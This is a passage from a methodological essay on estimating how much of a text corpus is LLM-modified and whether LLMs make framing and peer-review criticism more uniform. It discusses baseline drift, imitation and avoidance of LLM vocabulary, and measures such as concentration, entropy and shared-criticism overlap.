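Changing the prompt has only a small effect on a word-based estimate. In another test, Liang and colleagues generated the LLM reviews in the mixtures with a much longer prompt than the one they used for their reference. The method then estimated a true share of 25% as 21.1% to 23.2%, only one or two points lower than before.

The effect on a count of criteria could be far greater. The longer prompt told the model to discuss originality, quality, clarity and significance, and mentioned lack of novelty and insufficient experiments as possible weaknesses. Nobody seems to have counted the criteria in these reviews, but a model told to discuss originality will presumably do so nearly every time.

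Suppose originality comes up in 50% of human reviews, 40% of LLM reviews written with the short prompt and 95% of those written with the long one. If LLMs wrote 20% of the reviews, all with the long prompt, originality would come up in 59% of the corpus. With the short prompt as the reference, the mixture equation gives an LLM share of 0.09/(−0.10), or −90%, because the change of prompt reverses the sign of the difference between the LLM and human rates. A negative share is obviously wrong, but a smaller mismatch between prompts would give a plausible number, and the error would be harder to notice.

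Opinion essays are similarly sensitive to the prompt. When Kim and colleagues asked models for variety, their main arguments became far more varied. A model can follow almost any instruction about what to argue and still use the same adjectives often.

Users often name the reasons themselves, such as by asking for a letter that opposes opt-out donation on the grounds that people who read poorly will miss the official notice. In the model with two shares, this text counts as edited, not drafted, because a person chose its frame. It shouldn't go into the reference for drafted text, or r will partly measure what people already believe. Text from prompts that specify only an audience, a length or a side does belong there, because the LLM still chooses the considerations.

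If the human writers followed written instructions, such as a conference's reviewer form or an exam question, a researcher can put those into the prompt word for word, so that people and LLMs respond to the same request. For other texts, the researcher would have to collect realistic prompts. The 303 prompts from *EditLens* cover many kinds of editing, but Thai and colleagues got most of them by asking chatbots, so they aren't a sample of what people type. A researcher without such a sample could generate several references with different prompts and models, and report how much the estimated share varies between them.

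## Changes in human framing that can pass for LLM text

Even with a perfect LLM reference, the estimate can be wrong, because people may have changed how they frame an issue since the human reference texts were written. This baseline drift has little effect on estimates based on rare marker words, but it can badly distort an estimate based on a common frame.

### The size of the error

Suppose human use of a frame has moved from p to p + δ, but the researcher still uses the old p. The corpus frequency is then

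q = (1 − α)(p + δ) + αr

and the usual formula gives

(q − p) / (r − p) = α + (1 − α)δ / (r − p)

The last term is the error. It is the drift divided by the gap, multiplied by the share of the corpus that people wrote.

The common frame from earlier occurs in 30% of human texts and 40% of LLM texts. If the true LLM share is 20% and human use of the frame rises by two points, the error is 0.8 × 0.02/0.10, or 16 points, so the estimate is 36%. A larger corpus wouldn't reduce this error, because it comes from the change in human use and not from sampling.

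Changes in human writing distort the estimate much less when the marker is a rare word than when it is a frame. If LLMs use a word in 3.5% of sentences and human use grows by a fifth, from 0.10% to 0.12%, the estimated share of LLM-modified text rises by about 0.6 percentage points. The error is small because the change in human use is tiny compared with the gap between human and LLM use.

The table shows both methods when the true share is 20%. As before, the frequencies are invented.

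| Feature | Human use in the reference | Human use now | LLM use | Estimated share | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker word | 0.10% | 0.12% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 0.7% |
| Common frame | 30% | 32% | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| Common frame | 30% | 36% | 40% | 68% | 10% |
| Personal-experience argument | 25% | 23% | 2% | 27% | 25% |
| Personal-experience argument | 25% | 20% | 2% | 37% | 34% |

The error grows if the cause of the drift also affects LLM text. After a scandal at a transplant hospital, for example, people would also ask LLMs to write about it. If a frame then became two percentage points more common in both human and LLM text, the estimate from the common frame would be 40%.

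For the personal-experience argument, the lower bound fails because it exceeds the true share. The bound needs no LLM reference, but it assumes that people write as they used to. It holds only if human use of the argument has fallen by no more than αr/(1 − α), which here is half a percentage point. For the common frame, the bound is based on the frequency of texts without the frame, which could fall by 15 percentage points among human-written texts before the bound failed.

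When LLMs almost never use an argument, the lower bound it gives is close to the true share, so even a small drop in people's own use of the argument can push the bound above that share. Taking the highest bound from a list of frames makes this worse, because it favours whichever frame people have abandoned fastest.

### Events and news cycles

Shifts of this size happened long before ChatGPT. *A Systematic Media Frame Analysis of 1.5 Million New York Times Articles* (Kwak, An and Ahn, 2020) used a BERT model fine-tuned on the Media Frames Corpus to assign one frame to each article from 2000 to 2017. The Political frame averaged 8.9% of articles in the year to September 2016 and 10.0% in 2017, after the presidential election. If LLMs used this frame ten percentage points more often than journalists did, the estimated LLM share for 2017 would be 11%.

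The Policy Prescription frame fell from about 5% of articles to 2.5% in late 2004 and stayed there. This frame would give a lower bound of 1 − 2.5/5, wrongly implying that at least half of the newspaper in 2005 was LLM-modified. The drop may reflect a new web page layout that changed the classifier's labels, rather than a change in journalism. The words most typical of the frame in these data include "feedback", "cooking" and "purchase", which look like links on a web page.

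Framing of a single issue can change within weeks. Kwak and colleagues followed coverage for four weeks after the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting. Morality was the most common frame at first, at 18.6% of articles, but by the end the Political frame was the most common, at 40.7%. After Hurricane Katrina, the Economic frame rose from 21.4% to 27.5% over four weeks.

ChatGPT's release was also a news event. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared sentences about AI from before and after it. The study counted semantic frames, which are types of situation, such as somebody making a statement, rather than considerations like cost or fairness. The frequency of several frames changed, and AI systems appeared much more often as the speaker. In a corpus about AI, the human reference texts from before the release and the target texts from after it therefore come from different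 phases of the debate.

The pandemic probably made the Health and Safety frame more common in many debates in 2020 and 2021, so a reference from those years would overstate how often people use the frame now.

The best way to keep events from distorting the estimate is to study texts that don't depend on the news, such as answers to a fixed exam question. If the corpus has to be news, the reference and target texts should both cover many issues and several years, so that no single event dominates.

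### Changing topics

A frame's overall frequency can change because people write about different topics, even if they frame each topic as before. Suppose the economic frame occurs in 60% of texts about tobacco taxes and 20% of texts about smoking in restaurants. If a quarter of the human texts are about taxes and the rest about restaurants, the frame's overall frequency is 30%. If the share about taxes grows to 30%, the frequency rises to 32%. This is the same two-point drift that turned an estimate of 20% into 36%.

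The remedy is to calculate p and r separately for each topic and weight them by each topic's share of the target corpus. In this example, the corrected p would be 32% and the error would disappear. But if LLMs also influence which topics people write about, reweighting removes that influence along with the drift. Defining topics too narrowly is also a problem, because a topic such as "the cost of tobacco taxes to poor smokers" is already a frame.

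Studies of words can also separate topic from style by having an LLM paraphrase older texts, which keeps the topic fixed, and comparing the paraphrases with the originals. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) used this method, concluded that topics and style changed in parallel, and attributed the change in style to LLMs.

In the working paper *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) applied the excess-vocabulary method to Korean and tried two controls for topic. In 2026, the share of abstracts with at least one word from a set of markers was 33.0 percentage points higher than expected. This excess fell to 14.7 points when Lee restricted the set to words that three LLM annotators all classified as style. Pairing each abstract with the most similar older abstract from the same journal instead gave an excess of 34.1 points. The first control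 probably removes genuine markers as well as topic words, which would explain some of the difference between the two results.

Paraphrasing would not help with frames, because a good paraphrase keeps the frame. A list of style words would not help either, because frames are too closely tied to the topic to list separately.

### Differences between countries, fields and venues

The drift formula also applies when the reference and the target come from different groups of people. In that case, δ is the difference in how often the two groups use the feature when they write without LLMs.

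Wu and Yao, in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, measured this error for words. They divided English-language journal articles into 18 country groups and 13 fields, which makes 234 combinations, and took up to 2,000 abstracts from 2020 for each. GPT-4o mini condensed each abstract into an outline, then expanded the outline back into an abstract. They used the original and rewritten abstracts to build one pooled set of word frequencies and a separate set for each combination.

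They then ran the maximum likelihood estimator of Liang and colleagues on articles from 2021, when the true share was zero. With the pooled reference, the average estimate across groups was 4.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The estimate was about 9% for the United States and other English-speaking countries, but at most about 1% for Russia. Estimates differed more between fields. They were below 1% for mathematics and physics, and 17% both for economics and management and for arts, humanities and education.

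To check whether chance could explain the spread, Wu and Yao shuffled the country and field labels 300 times and repeated the estimation. The averages then clustered around 3.5% in a roughly normal distribution, without the long tail of high estimates. Wu and Yao also examined the 20 words that the LLM favoured most strongly. The odds of "notably" appearing, for example, were about 60 times as high in the rewritten abstracts, but the strength of such preferences varied between groups. On average, about 80% of this variation was between countries within a field and 20% between fields.

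With a separate reference for each group, the standard deviation of the 2021 estimates fell from 5.2 points to 1.6. The average remained at 4% to 5%, although it should be close to zero with the correct p and a correct model. The excess more likely comes from the false independence assumption or from changes in writing between 2020 and 2021. Wu and Yao consider the average reasonable because human text naturally contains some words that LLMs use often, but the mixture equation already accounts for those words through p.

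In 2025, the pooled reference gave higher estimates than the separate references for the United States and the United Kingdom, and lower ones for Russia, Brazil and Japan. Its estimates were too high for economics and computer science, and too low for mathematics and biomedicine. Wu and Yao subtracted the average difference from these comparisons, so the results show which groups' estimates pooling raises or lowers relative to others, but not whether the pooled estimates are too high overall.

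These results add to the doubts about the comparison of research areas at ICLR. The false estimates for 2021 vary as widely as the ICLR estimates, although economics and physics differ more than two areas of machine learning do. The country estimates for PubMed Central don't have this particular problem, because Holzwarth and colleagues projected a separate trend for each country.

Frames probably differ between groups more than style words do, since economists, for example, discuss costs as part of their work. But a separate human reference for each group is harder to estimate precisely enough for frames. With 2,000 human texts per group, the frequency of a 30% frame has a standard error of about one percentage point. If the gap between human and LLM text is ten points and the true LLM share is 20%, this alone adds an error of about eight points to the estimated share. Merging groups that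 frame issues in similar ways would reduce the noise but could bring back some of the bias.

The mix of venues can also change over time. The Vietnamese archive that Lee used for comparison grew from 51 journals in 2019 to 110 in 2025. For the Korean analysis, Lee kept only journals with at least five abstracts in both the reference and target periods, which left 1,853 of 2,282. This prevents new journals from shifting the frequencies, but a journal's authors or editorial line can still change.

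### Guidelines

Writers sometimes raise a consideration because a conference asks for it. After 2019, conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) began to require or strongly encourage sections on limitations and ethics. An ethics section adds a moral or fairness frame to a paper, whether a human or an LLM wrote it.

These sections are a substantial part of the text. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026) compared ACL papers from 2019 with similar papers from 2026. Long papers grew by 36%, but only by 14% without the two sections.

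The study mainly examines the construction "rather than", which occurred seven times as often in 2026 as in 2019, and even more often in papers generated by GPT models. Writers are likely to state what their paper doesn't do in a limitations section, so some of the increase could come from the guideline, but it can't be much. Judging by the length figures, the two sections make up about 16% of a long paper, so "rather than" would have to occur in them roughly 40 times as often as in the 2019 papers to explain the whole rise.

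Format guidelines can have a larger effect. Lee found that phrases such as "conclusion and suggestions" occurred 33 times as often as expected in one year before ChatGPT, because some Korean journals had started to divide abstracts into labelled sections. Lee removed the labels, but the filter missed one heading without a colon, which still occurred at 1.7 times its expected frequency.

Conferences and journals publish their guidelines, so drift caused by a guideline is easier to trace than most. If a guideline asks for a separate section, a researcher can delete that section from every text. If it changes the whole text, as a new review form might, the reference texts should all date from after it took effect. If the guideline was introduced after ChatGPT, no such reference exists, and the researcher would have to compare venues that adopted the guideline with venues that didn't.

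### Imitation

LLMs can also influence human writing without producing any of it. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for this influence in speech, where people can't paste in an LLM's text. They transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had labeled unscripted.

The researchers estimated how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining other words whose frequencies had followed the same path before its release. This combination is called a synthetic control. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" occurred about 44% more often than its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after the release, with a 95% interval of 22% to 63%. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis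 with 28 earlier dates in place of the release date.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment covered only one session and only choices between synonyms, so it doesn't show that people adopt an LLM's arguments or keep its words for months.

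*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words such as "significant" also became more common in talks at machine-learning conferences. This is weaker evidence that people's own language has changed, because speakers often read from a script an LLM could have helped write.

When people imitate rare words from LLMs, they add little error to a word-based estimate. If human use of the marker word rose by 44%, the estimate would increase by about one point. If human use of a common frame rose by only 7%, from 30% to 32%, a frame-based estimate would increase by 16 points. Nobody seems to have measured whether people pick up frames from LLMs, but it is plausible, since people often repeat arguments they have read.

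Imitation is also the hardest kind of drift to detect. Suppose human use of every frame moves the same fraction m of the way from p towards r. Then

q = p + [α + (1 − α)m](r − p)

and every frame gives the same estimate, α + (1 − α)m. If the true share is 20% and m is 10%, the estimate is 28%. Most other drift would make the estimates from different frames disagree, which would alert the researcher. Here, they agree perfectly, and the frequencies are the same as if LLMs had written 28% of the texts and nobody had imitated them.

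If LLMs write whole texts, the features they favour should occur together, and the features they avoid should be missing from those texts. In Korean abstracts from 2026, Lee found a plain verb for "examine" in 7.3% of abstracts with a rising marker and 12.7% of the others. This suggests that style changed across whole abstracts, which fits LLM writing better than it fits people picking up single words. But, as Lee acknowledges, an author who had adopted the entire style would produce the same pattern.

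In the podcasts, words that ChatGPT rarely uses did not become rarer. If the same is true of arguments, people who imitate LLMs would pick up the frames LLMs often use more than they would drop the arguments LLMs leave out. That would be one reason to base the estimate on an argument that is disappearing, even though the bound it gives is fragile.

### Avoidance

People also avoid features they associate with LLMs. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers posted to arXiv from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" began to appear less often in April 2024, just after researchers identified such words as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant", a frequent word that had attracted less attention, kept becoming more common.

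They conclude that authors were avoiding the publicised words, since use of those words began to fall before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May. Newer models may have contributed later. Yakura and colleagues found that "delve" also fell below its expected frequency in podcasts, and point to both publicity and newer models that use the word less. Lee links a similar turnover in Korean to successive generations of models, because a Korean model from late 2024 still tends to use the markers that peaked that year.

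A fading research topic can also look like avoidance. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) searched computer science abstracts for words whose frequency rose by at least half and then declined, and used an LLM to separate topic words such as "blockchain" from style words such as "delve".

Avoidance lowers the estimate by reducing r when LLM users delete a marker from the output, and by reducing p when people who write without LLMs stop using it. For vanishing arguments, the equivalent is adding something human, such as an anecdote about one's grandmother. Frames should be harder to disguise than words, because changing an essay's main consideration means rewriting the essay, whereas anyone can delete "delve" in a second.

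### The share and the wider influence

Whether imitation counts as an error depends on the question the estimate is meant to answer. Suppose the two-point rise in the common frame comes entirely from people imitating LLMs. The frame then occurs in 33.6% of the corpus, compared with 30% in a world without LLMs. LLM-modified texts account for 2.0 points of this 3.6-point increase, and texts that people wrote themselves account for the other 1.6.

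The LLM-modified share of the corpus is 20%, so the estimate of 36% is wrong. But all 3.6 points count when measuring how much LLMs have changed the debate, and correcting for imitation would hide almost half of that effect. Kousha and Thelwall are careful about this distinction. They treat their word counts as evidence of changing language and don't claim that the counts prove how authors use LLMs.

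### Designs that can expose drift

When α is zero, the estimate equals δ/(r − p), so a placebo test on years before ChatGPT measures drift directly. The time between the reference and the placebo year should be as long as in the real analysis. *Beyond Via* fitted straight lines to word frequencies up to 2021 and found that the lines predicted the first ten months of 2022 reasonably well. But a study of text from 2026 whose reference ends in 2022 has to project four years ahead.

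Lee ran placebo tests spanning up to four years. Among words at least 1.5 times as common as expected, the highest excess was between 0.1 and 2.2 points, which is small compared with 16.1 points for 2026 on the same measure. Without that restriction, the highest excess ranged from 0.7 to 6.3 points, always for a very common word. Frames are also common, and with a gap of ten points, a drift of 6.3 points would produce a false share of 63%. Researchers should therefore run the test on frames and use the spread of the results as a margin of error. Placebo tests can't measure changes that happened only after 2022, including any human imitation of LLMs.

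Comparing texts on the same subject, such as reviews of one paper or essays on one question, removes the effect of topic. If a school sets the same essay question every year, comparing the answers over time also holds the instructions fixed. However, the pupils change, events change what they think of, and they may have picked up arguments from an LLM.

Most of the Korean articles also have an English abstract, so Lee matched the abstracts in the two languages. Each pair has the same authors, journal and subject. The English abstracts showed an excess in 2023, and the Korean ones only in late 2024. A change in research topics would have appeared in both languages at the same time, so it can't be the whole explanation.

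Group-specific references remove differences that existed before ChatGPT and have stayed the same since. They can't correct for a group that has changed, such as economists who have become more interested in fairness.

Another check uses frames whose frequency LLM use shouldn't affect. In the organ donation example, the economic frame occurs in 20% of both human and LLM texts, so its frequency should stay at 20% whatever the LLM share is. If it rises to 24%, either people have changed how they frame the issue or the LLM reference is wrong. If it stays at 20%, people may still have changed how they use other frames. The researcher should choose these control frames before looking at the target corpus, to avoid picking ones whose frequency happened not to change. Yakura and colleagues could build their synthetic controls from a large vocabulary, but a codebook with fifteen frames offers very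 few candidates.

The most direct solution would be a present-day human reference, such as essays that students write by hand under supervision. Their frame frequencies would reflect recent events and imitation. But students aren't representative of newspaper columnists or peer reviewers, and without access to sources they would probably cite fewer statistics. They could also memorise an argument from an LLM beforehand.

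Tests on artificial mixtures can't replace these checks, because the human texts in them date from before ChatGPT. The mixtures of Liang and colleagues contain at most about two years of drift, and the simulation by Holzwarth and colleagues contains none. Harder mixtures, with a reference from 2018 and human texts from early 2022, would include four years of real drift. They would show how far human framing moves without LLMs, but they would miss any changes since 2022 that come from people imitating or avoiding LLMs.

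## From an estimated share to the uniformity of framing

Even without these errors, the estimate would give only the share of LLM-modified text, not how alike the texts are. A corpus can become more varied as LLM text enters it, and framing can become more uniform while the share stays the same.

### The chance that two texts share a frame

A simple measure of uniformity is concentration, the chance that two randomly chosen texts have the same frame. If each text has one frame, this is

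C = Σ qₖ²

Concentration is 1 if every text uses the same frame, and 1/K if K frames are equally common.

Suppose that people writing about organ donation use a fairness frame 70% of the time, a health frame 20% and an economic frame 10%, while LLMs use them 10%, 80% and 10% of the time. (The numbers in this section are invented unless a source is named.)

| LLM share | Fairness | Health | Economics | Concentration |
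|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.54 |
| 33% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 16% | 74% | 10% | 0.58 |
| 100% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.66 |

The LLM texts are more uniform than the human ones, but adding them to the corpus makes it more varied at first, because LLMs often use a frame that people rarely use. Concentration is lowest at an LLM share of 42% and stays below the human level until the share reaches 83%. Shares of a third and a half give the same concentration, so neither the share nor the concentration can be worked out from the other.

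The general formula separates the three kinds of pair:

C = (1 − α)² C(human, human) + 2α(1 − α) C(human, LLM) + α² C(LLM, LLM)

Concentration falls at first whenever a human text and an LLM text match less often (0.24 in the example) than two human texts do (0.54). If LLMs instead favoured the fairness frame more than people do, concentration would rise from the start.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared peer reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. But replacing one human reviewer with an AI barely reduced the variety of the panel, because AI reviewers rarely repeated what the human ones wrote. If a mixed pair also overlaps 3.4% of the time, and LLMs write a share α of the reviews, the average overlap between two reviews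 is 3.4 + 17.5α² percent. That would be 3.6% if LLMs wrote a tenth of the reviews and 7.8% if they wrote half.

The pairs should consist of texts on the same question. Otherwise, concentration also rises when more people write about the same topic.

### Frame and stance together

Concentration ignores which side a text is on. Two quantities from information theory can take stance into account. The first is entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict a text's frame:

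H = −Σ qₖ log₂ qₖ

Entropy is zero if every text has the same frame, and 1 bit if the texts are split evenly between two frames. The within-stance entropy is the average of the entropies for supporters and opponents, weighted by the number of texts on each side.

The other quantity is the mutual information between frame and stance, which is the overall entropy minus the within-stance entropy. It measures how much knowing a text's stance helps predict its frame.

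In every row of the next table, half of the texts argue for opt-out donation and half argue against it. Each text uses either a welfare frame (what happens to patients) or a fairness frame.

| Corpus | Welfare frame, for | Welfare frame, against | Overall entropy | Within-stance entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human | 80% | 20% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Half LLM | 80% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
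| All LLM | 80% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| One frame per side | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the all-LLM corpus, opponents argue from welfare as often as supporters do. The chance that two texts on opposite sides share a frame is 0.68, compared with 0.32 in the human corpus.

The within-stance entropy is 0.72 bits in both corpora, so it does not reflect this change. It even rises when half of the texts are by LLMs, since opponents then use both frames equally often. Conversely, the overall entropy in the last row is the same as in the human corpus, although each side has only one frame left. A researcher therefore needs to report both the within-stance entropy and the mutual information.

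Mutual information also falls when opponents start to answer the supporters' case about welfare, so a fall isn't always a loss.

Small samples inflate estimates of mutual information, because chance alone produces some association between frame and stance. For two stances and K frames in n texts, the excess is roughly (K − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits. With fifteen frames and 200 texts, this is about 0.05 bits, which is most of the 0.07 in the second row. Shuffling the stance labels many times and recalculating the mutual information each time gives an estimate of the excess.

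### Reasons on the same side

Nobody seems to have published these quantities for human and LLM frames, but two recent studies measure how varied the reasons are when the conclusion is fixed or nearly so. One is the study of opinion essays by Kim and colleagues, who compared supporting reasons among essays with the same main argument. The share of arguments that count as unique depends on the sample size m. For an argument that matches d of the other N − 1 arguments in its group, the chance of having no match in the sample is

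C(N − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(N − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If an argument matches one of eight others and the sample size is five, this is 35/70, or one half. For a sample of two, the average over all arguments is simply 1 minus the chance that two of them match. Larger samples suit specific arguments better than broad frames, because with only fifteen frames almost every text in a large sample would have a match.

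When Kim and colleagues asked the models for varied answers, the models supported the proposition about as often as people did, but only 22.9% of their reasons were unique, compared with 41.0% for people. The two results come from different subsets of the debates, but they suggest that models can match people's balance of stances and still give a narrower range of reasons. In the longer *Boston Review* essays, 42.2% of human reasons and 16.3% of LLM reasons were unique.

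*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found something similar in moral dilemmas. The justifications from 13 LLMs had nearly the same profile across six dilemmas. Some models paired justifications from a high stage of moral reasoning with choices from a low one, so a model's justifications can't reliably be inferred from its choices.

Uniformity can also grow while the share stays the same. Kim and colleagues gave essays to six automatic evaluators, including reward models, which developers use to train LLMs to give answers people prefer. All six tended to prefer essays whose main argument also appeared in other essays. For human essays, they showed this preference in 59% to 75% of debates, although the lowest figure was not statistically significant. If developers train on such preferences, each new model might use fewer frames than the last, even if people use LLMs no more often.

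### Holding stance fixed

A change in the mix of stances can change the frame totals even if each frame stays equally common within each stance. Suppose that in both corpora the economic frame occurs in 20% of texts for opt-out donation, 20% of texts against it and 60% of neutral texts, which tend to weigh costs and benefits. If the older corpus is 45% for, 45% against and 10% neutral, and the new one is 35% for, 35% against and 30% neutral, the economic frame rises from 24% to 32% of all texts.

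The remedy is standardisation, which demographers use to compare death rates between countries with different age structures. One calculates the frame's frequency within each stance, then averages with fixed weights:

standardised frequency = Σ wₛ × (frequency of the frame within stance s)

With the older corpus's weights of 45%, 45% and 10%, the standardised frequency is 24% in both corpora, so the whole increase came from the change in the mix of stances.

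Estimating the share of LLM-modified text requires different weights. If a scandal has turned many people against opt-out donation, the old human frequency p is wrong for the corpus as a whole, but the old frequencies within each stance may still be right. A researcher can then estimate α separately for each stance and average the results, weighting each by that stance's current share of the corpus. This removes the baseline drift caused by people changing sides, but not the drift caused by changes in how people on the same side argue.

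The main objection to standardising is that LLM use itself affects stance. The heavy LLM users studied by Abdulhai and colleagues wrote far more neutral essays than people writing alone. If LLMs caused the rise in neutral texts in the example, they also caused the eight-point rise in the economic frame, and standardising would remove a real effect. Readers would see more economic arguments whatever the reason. It is therefore best to report both the total change and the part that remains when stance is held fixed.

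Even the standardised figure can mislead, because LLM use may change who counts as a supporter. Suppose 35 of 45 supporters are firm and use the economic frame 10% of the time, while the other ten are lukewarm and use it 55% of the time, for an overall rate of 20%. If LLMs make the ten lukewarm texts neutral without changing their frames, the rate among the remaining supporters drops to 10%, so the comparison within stances wrongly shows a change in framing. An experiment could avoid this by asking people for their view before randomly giving some of them access to an LLM, then grouping the texts by that earlier view.

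### Similar reviews of the same paper

Liang and colleagues looked for a link between LLM use and uniformity in real peer reviews. For each paper, they converted all the reviews into embeddings and averaged them. They put the review closest to this average into a "convergent" group and the farthest into a "divergent" group, then estimated the share of LLM-modified sentences in each group.

| Conference | Divergent reviews | Convergent reviews |
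|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 7.2% | 13.1% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 6.1% | 11.6% |
| CoRL 2023 | 5.1% | 7.6% |
| EMNLP 2023 | 12.8% | 19.6% |

The share was higher in the convergent reviews at all four conferences, although the intervals for CoRL overlap. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that LLMs make feedback more homogeneous.

That reading is doubtful, because at these shares few papers would have had two LLM reviews that could resemble each other. If LLMs wrote a tenth of all reviews, distributed independently across papers, an LLM review on a paper with four reviews would be that paper's only LLM review 73% of the time. The result may instead mean that an LLM review resembles the average of several human reviews. A review that briefly mentions everything would resemble that average, even if it didn't make the set of reviews less varied.

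Embeddings also mix several kinds of similarity. Two reviews can be close because they raise the same problem, use the same phrases, or are both negative. Wording is a particular concern because α is estimated from adjectives. Typical LLM adjectives raise a review's α and also affect its embedding.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, also used embeddings. They had AI agents review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882 when AI agents wrote them and 0.811 when people did. The gap grew relative to the spread when they compared only the weaknesses and questions, so they conclude that the substance of the criticism converges too.

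But those sections also contain stock phrases. The GPT reviewer wrote "if not, can you comment on" for 13.3% of papers, and Claude wrote "how does the method handle" for 21.7%. No phrase was this common in the human reviews. Two reviews can share such a phrase even when their questions are about different things.

*When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that training a model on AI-written reviews made its reviews of the same paper more alike. It acknowledges that embeddings may measure style instead of substance.

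### Counting shared criticisms

*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) avoids much of this problem by counting criticisms. An LLM lists every problem that a review raises, leaving out praise. In a second step, it receives only the lists for one paper and groups the entries that describe the same problem. The overlap between two reviews is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. Because it covers only criticisms, this overlap comes close to measuring the variety of reasons on one side.

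At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviews listed about as many problems as before, but a third review added an average of only 5.46 new problems to those in the first two, down from 6.12.

Gusev also compared reviews of the same paper using MELD, a detector of LLM text. Pairs of flagged reviews overlapped more than pairs of unflagged ones, by 3.0 percentage points in 2024–2025 and 4.5 in 2026–2027. To test the effect of wording, Gusev had an LLM rewrite pairs of human reviews from before 2023 while keeping their points. Polishing raised the overlap by 0.5 percentage points and rewriting from an outline raised it by 0.9, so wording explains only part of the gap. When Gusev treated the 45% of pre-ChatGPT reviews with the highest MELD scores as flagged, the gap was negative or close to zero, so the detector isn't simply flagging people who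 make common criticisms.

These results are the best evidence so far that LLM reviews share content as well as style, but they have weaknesses. Human labels confirm that the LLM finds the criticisms, but only other LLMs checked how it groups them. The LLM also missed more matches in papers without flagged reviews, so comparisons between papers are less reliable than comparisons within a paper. Reviewers who use LLMs may also differ from those who don't, so Gusev makes no causal claim.

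The jump from 2026 to 2027 is harder to interpret than the gap within papers. Gusev calls the two years directly comparable because both samples contain reviews from the discussion phase. But ICLR also changed its form for 2027 to ask for "critical weaknesses" instead of "weaknesses", which may have steered reviewers towards the same major faults. The new wording probably doesn't explain the whole jump, because an extra field on clarity and novelty in the 2023 form raised the overlap by only about one point.

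The growing share of flagged reviews doesn't explain much of the jump either. MELD flagged 44.6% of reviews in 2026 and 62.7% in 2027. If flags are independent, the proportion of pairs with two flagged reviews rose from about 20% to 39%. Multiplying that increase by the within-paper gap (4.5 or 7.7 points, depending on the method) accounts for only 0.9 to 1.5 points of the 9.3-point rise in overlap. A second detector, GigaCheck, flagged almost the same share in both years, 16.5% and 16.8%. Most of the rise must therefore have come from greater overlap between reviews of the same type.

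Even pairs of unflagged reviews overlapped more, at 14.5% compared with 10.8% the year before. The new form and undetected LLM text may both have contributed. Some reviewers may also have put an LLM's criticisms into their own words, which neither a detector nor a word-based estimator would catch.
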